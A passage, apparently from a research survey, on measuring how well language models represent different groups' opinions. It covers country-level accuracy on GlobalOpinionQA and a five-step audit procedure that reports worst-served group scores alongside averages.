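| Average | 3.79 | 4.29 | 0.50 |

Republicans got the worst answers by a wide margin, both before and after the improvement, even though they are numerous and politically influential in the United States and their arguments are easy to find online. A developer who checked only the groups usually called minorities would have missed this.

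On GlobalOpinionQA, the examples raised average accuracy across 13 countries from 63.9% to 71.7%. Accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and fell for Brazil.

Mahbub and colleagues then added four human labels for each of the three countries with the lowest accuracy, choosing the questions on which the method was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. They suggest that a little human input matters most for populations that are scarce in training data. That may be right for Nigeria, but Britain, which is well represented in English-language text, was also one of the three. The experiment used one fixed random seed, so some of Nigeria's gain could be luck. The search favors consistent sets of guesses, and a consistent set can be mostly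 wrong until a few correct answers change the search's direction.

Like steering accuracy in general, these accuracy scores count only each group's most common answer. Results broken down by group therefore still hide disagreement within each group, just as an overall average hides disagreement between groups, and a developer may need to look at divisions within the group as well.

### An audit procedure

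The following steps combine these checks. The first one applies only to systems with a value pool, and the others work with any system.

1. **Selection rates by value.** Count how often the system picks each value in each mode, and compare this with how often people who hold the value find it relevant. Investigate any value with much lower recall than the rest, starting with its name and description. Keep the comments and final answers as well, to see where selected values disappear.

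2. **Scores by group.** Collect reference opinions from people, with extra participants from small groups. Calculate coverage, representation or JS distance for each group, and report the number of people behind every figure. With 60 raters, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Ask the questions again with the user's belief stated.

3. **The worst-served group.** Report the lowest group score next to the average. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If ten groups have 50 raters each and 60% of every group would truly feel represented, the lowest observed rate will be about 49% on average. To correct for this, use half of the data to find the worst-served group and the other half to measure its score.

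4. **Faithfulness judged by members.** Show people the part of the answer that is supposed to express their view, and ask whether they would accept it as a fair statement of what they think. Ask separately whether the whole answer treats the view fairly, since an accurate statement can come just before an unfair dismissal. Mix in statements written by other members. If members accept only 70% of those, a system that reaches 65% is doing well.

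5. **The same tests on a fine-tuned model.** Use the same questions, participants and judge, and keep the reference opinions out of the training data.

For a fine-tuned model, which has no selection rates, the developer can sample many answers to each question and count how often each view appears. If a view appears in none of 60 answers, its true rate is probably below 5%. If a model lists perspectives before summarising them, the developer needs to count the views in the list and the summary separately.

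The comparison should include the worst-served group even when one system has a clearly better average. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that the gains from personalisation vary with people's priorities, and training a model with a max-min objective may lower its average in order to help the worst-served group. Suppose VISPA represents 62% of participants on average and 40% of the worst-served group, while a fine-tuned model represents 68% and 25%. Neither system is better on both measures, so someone has to decide how much the difference for that group matters, and its members should have a say.
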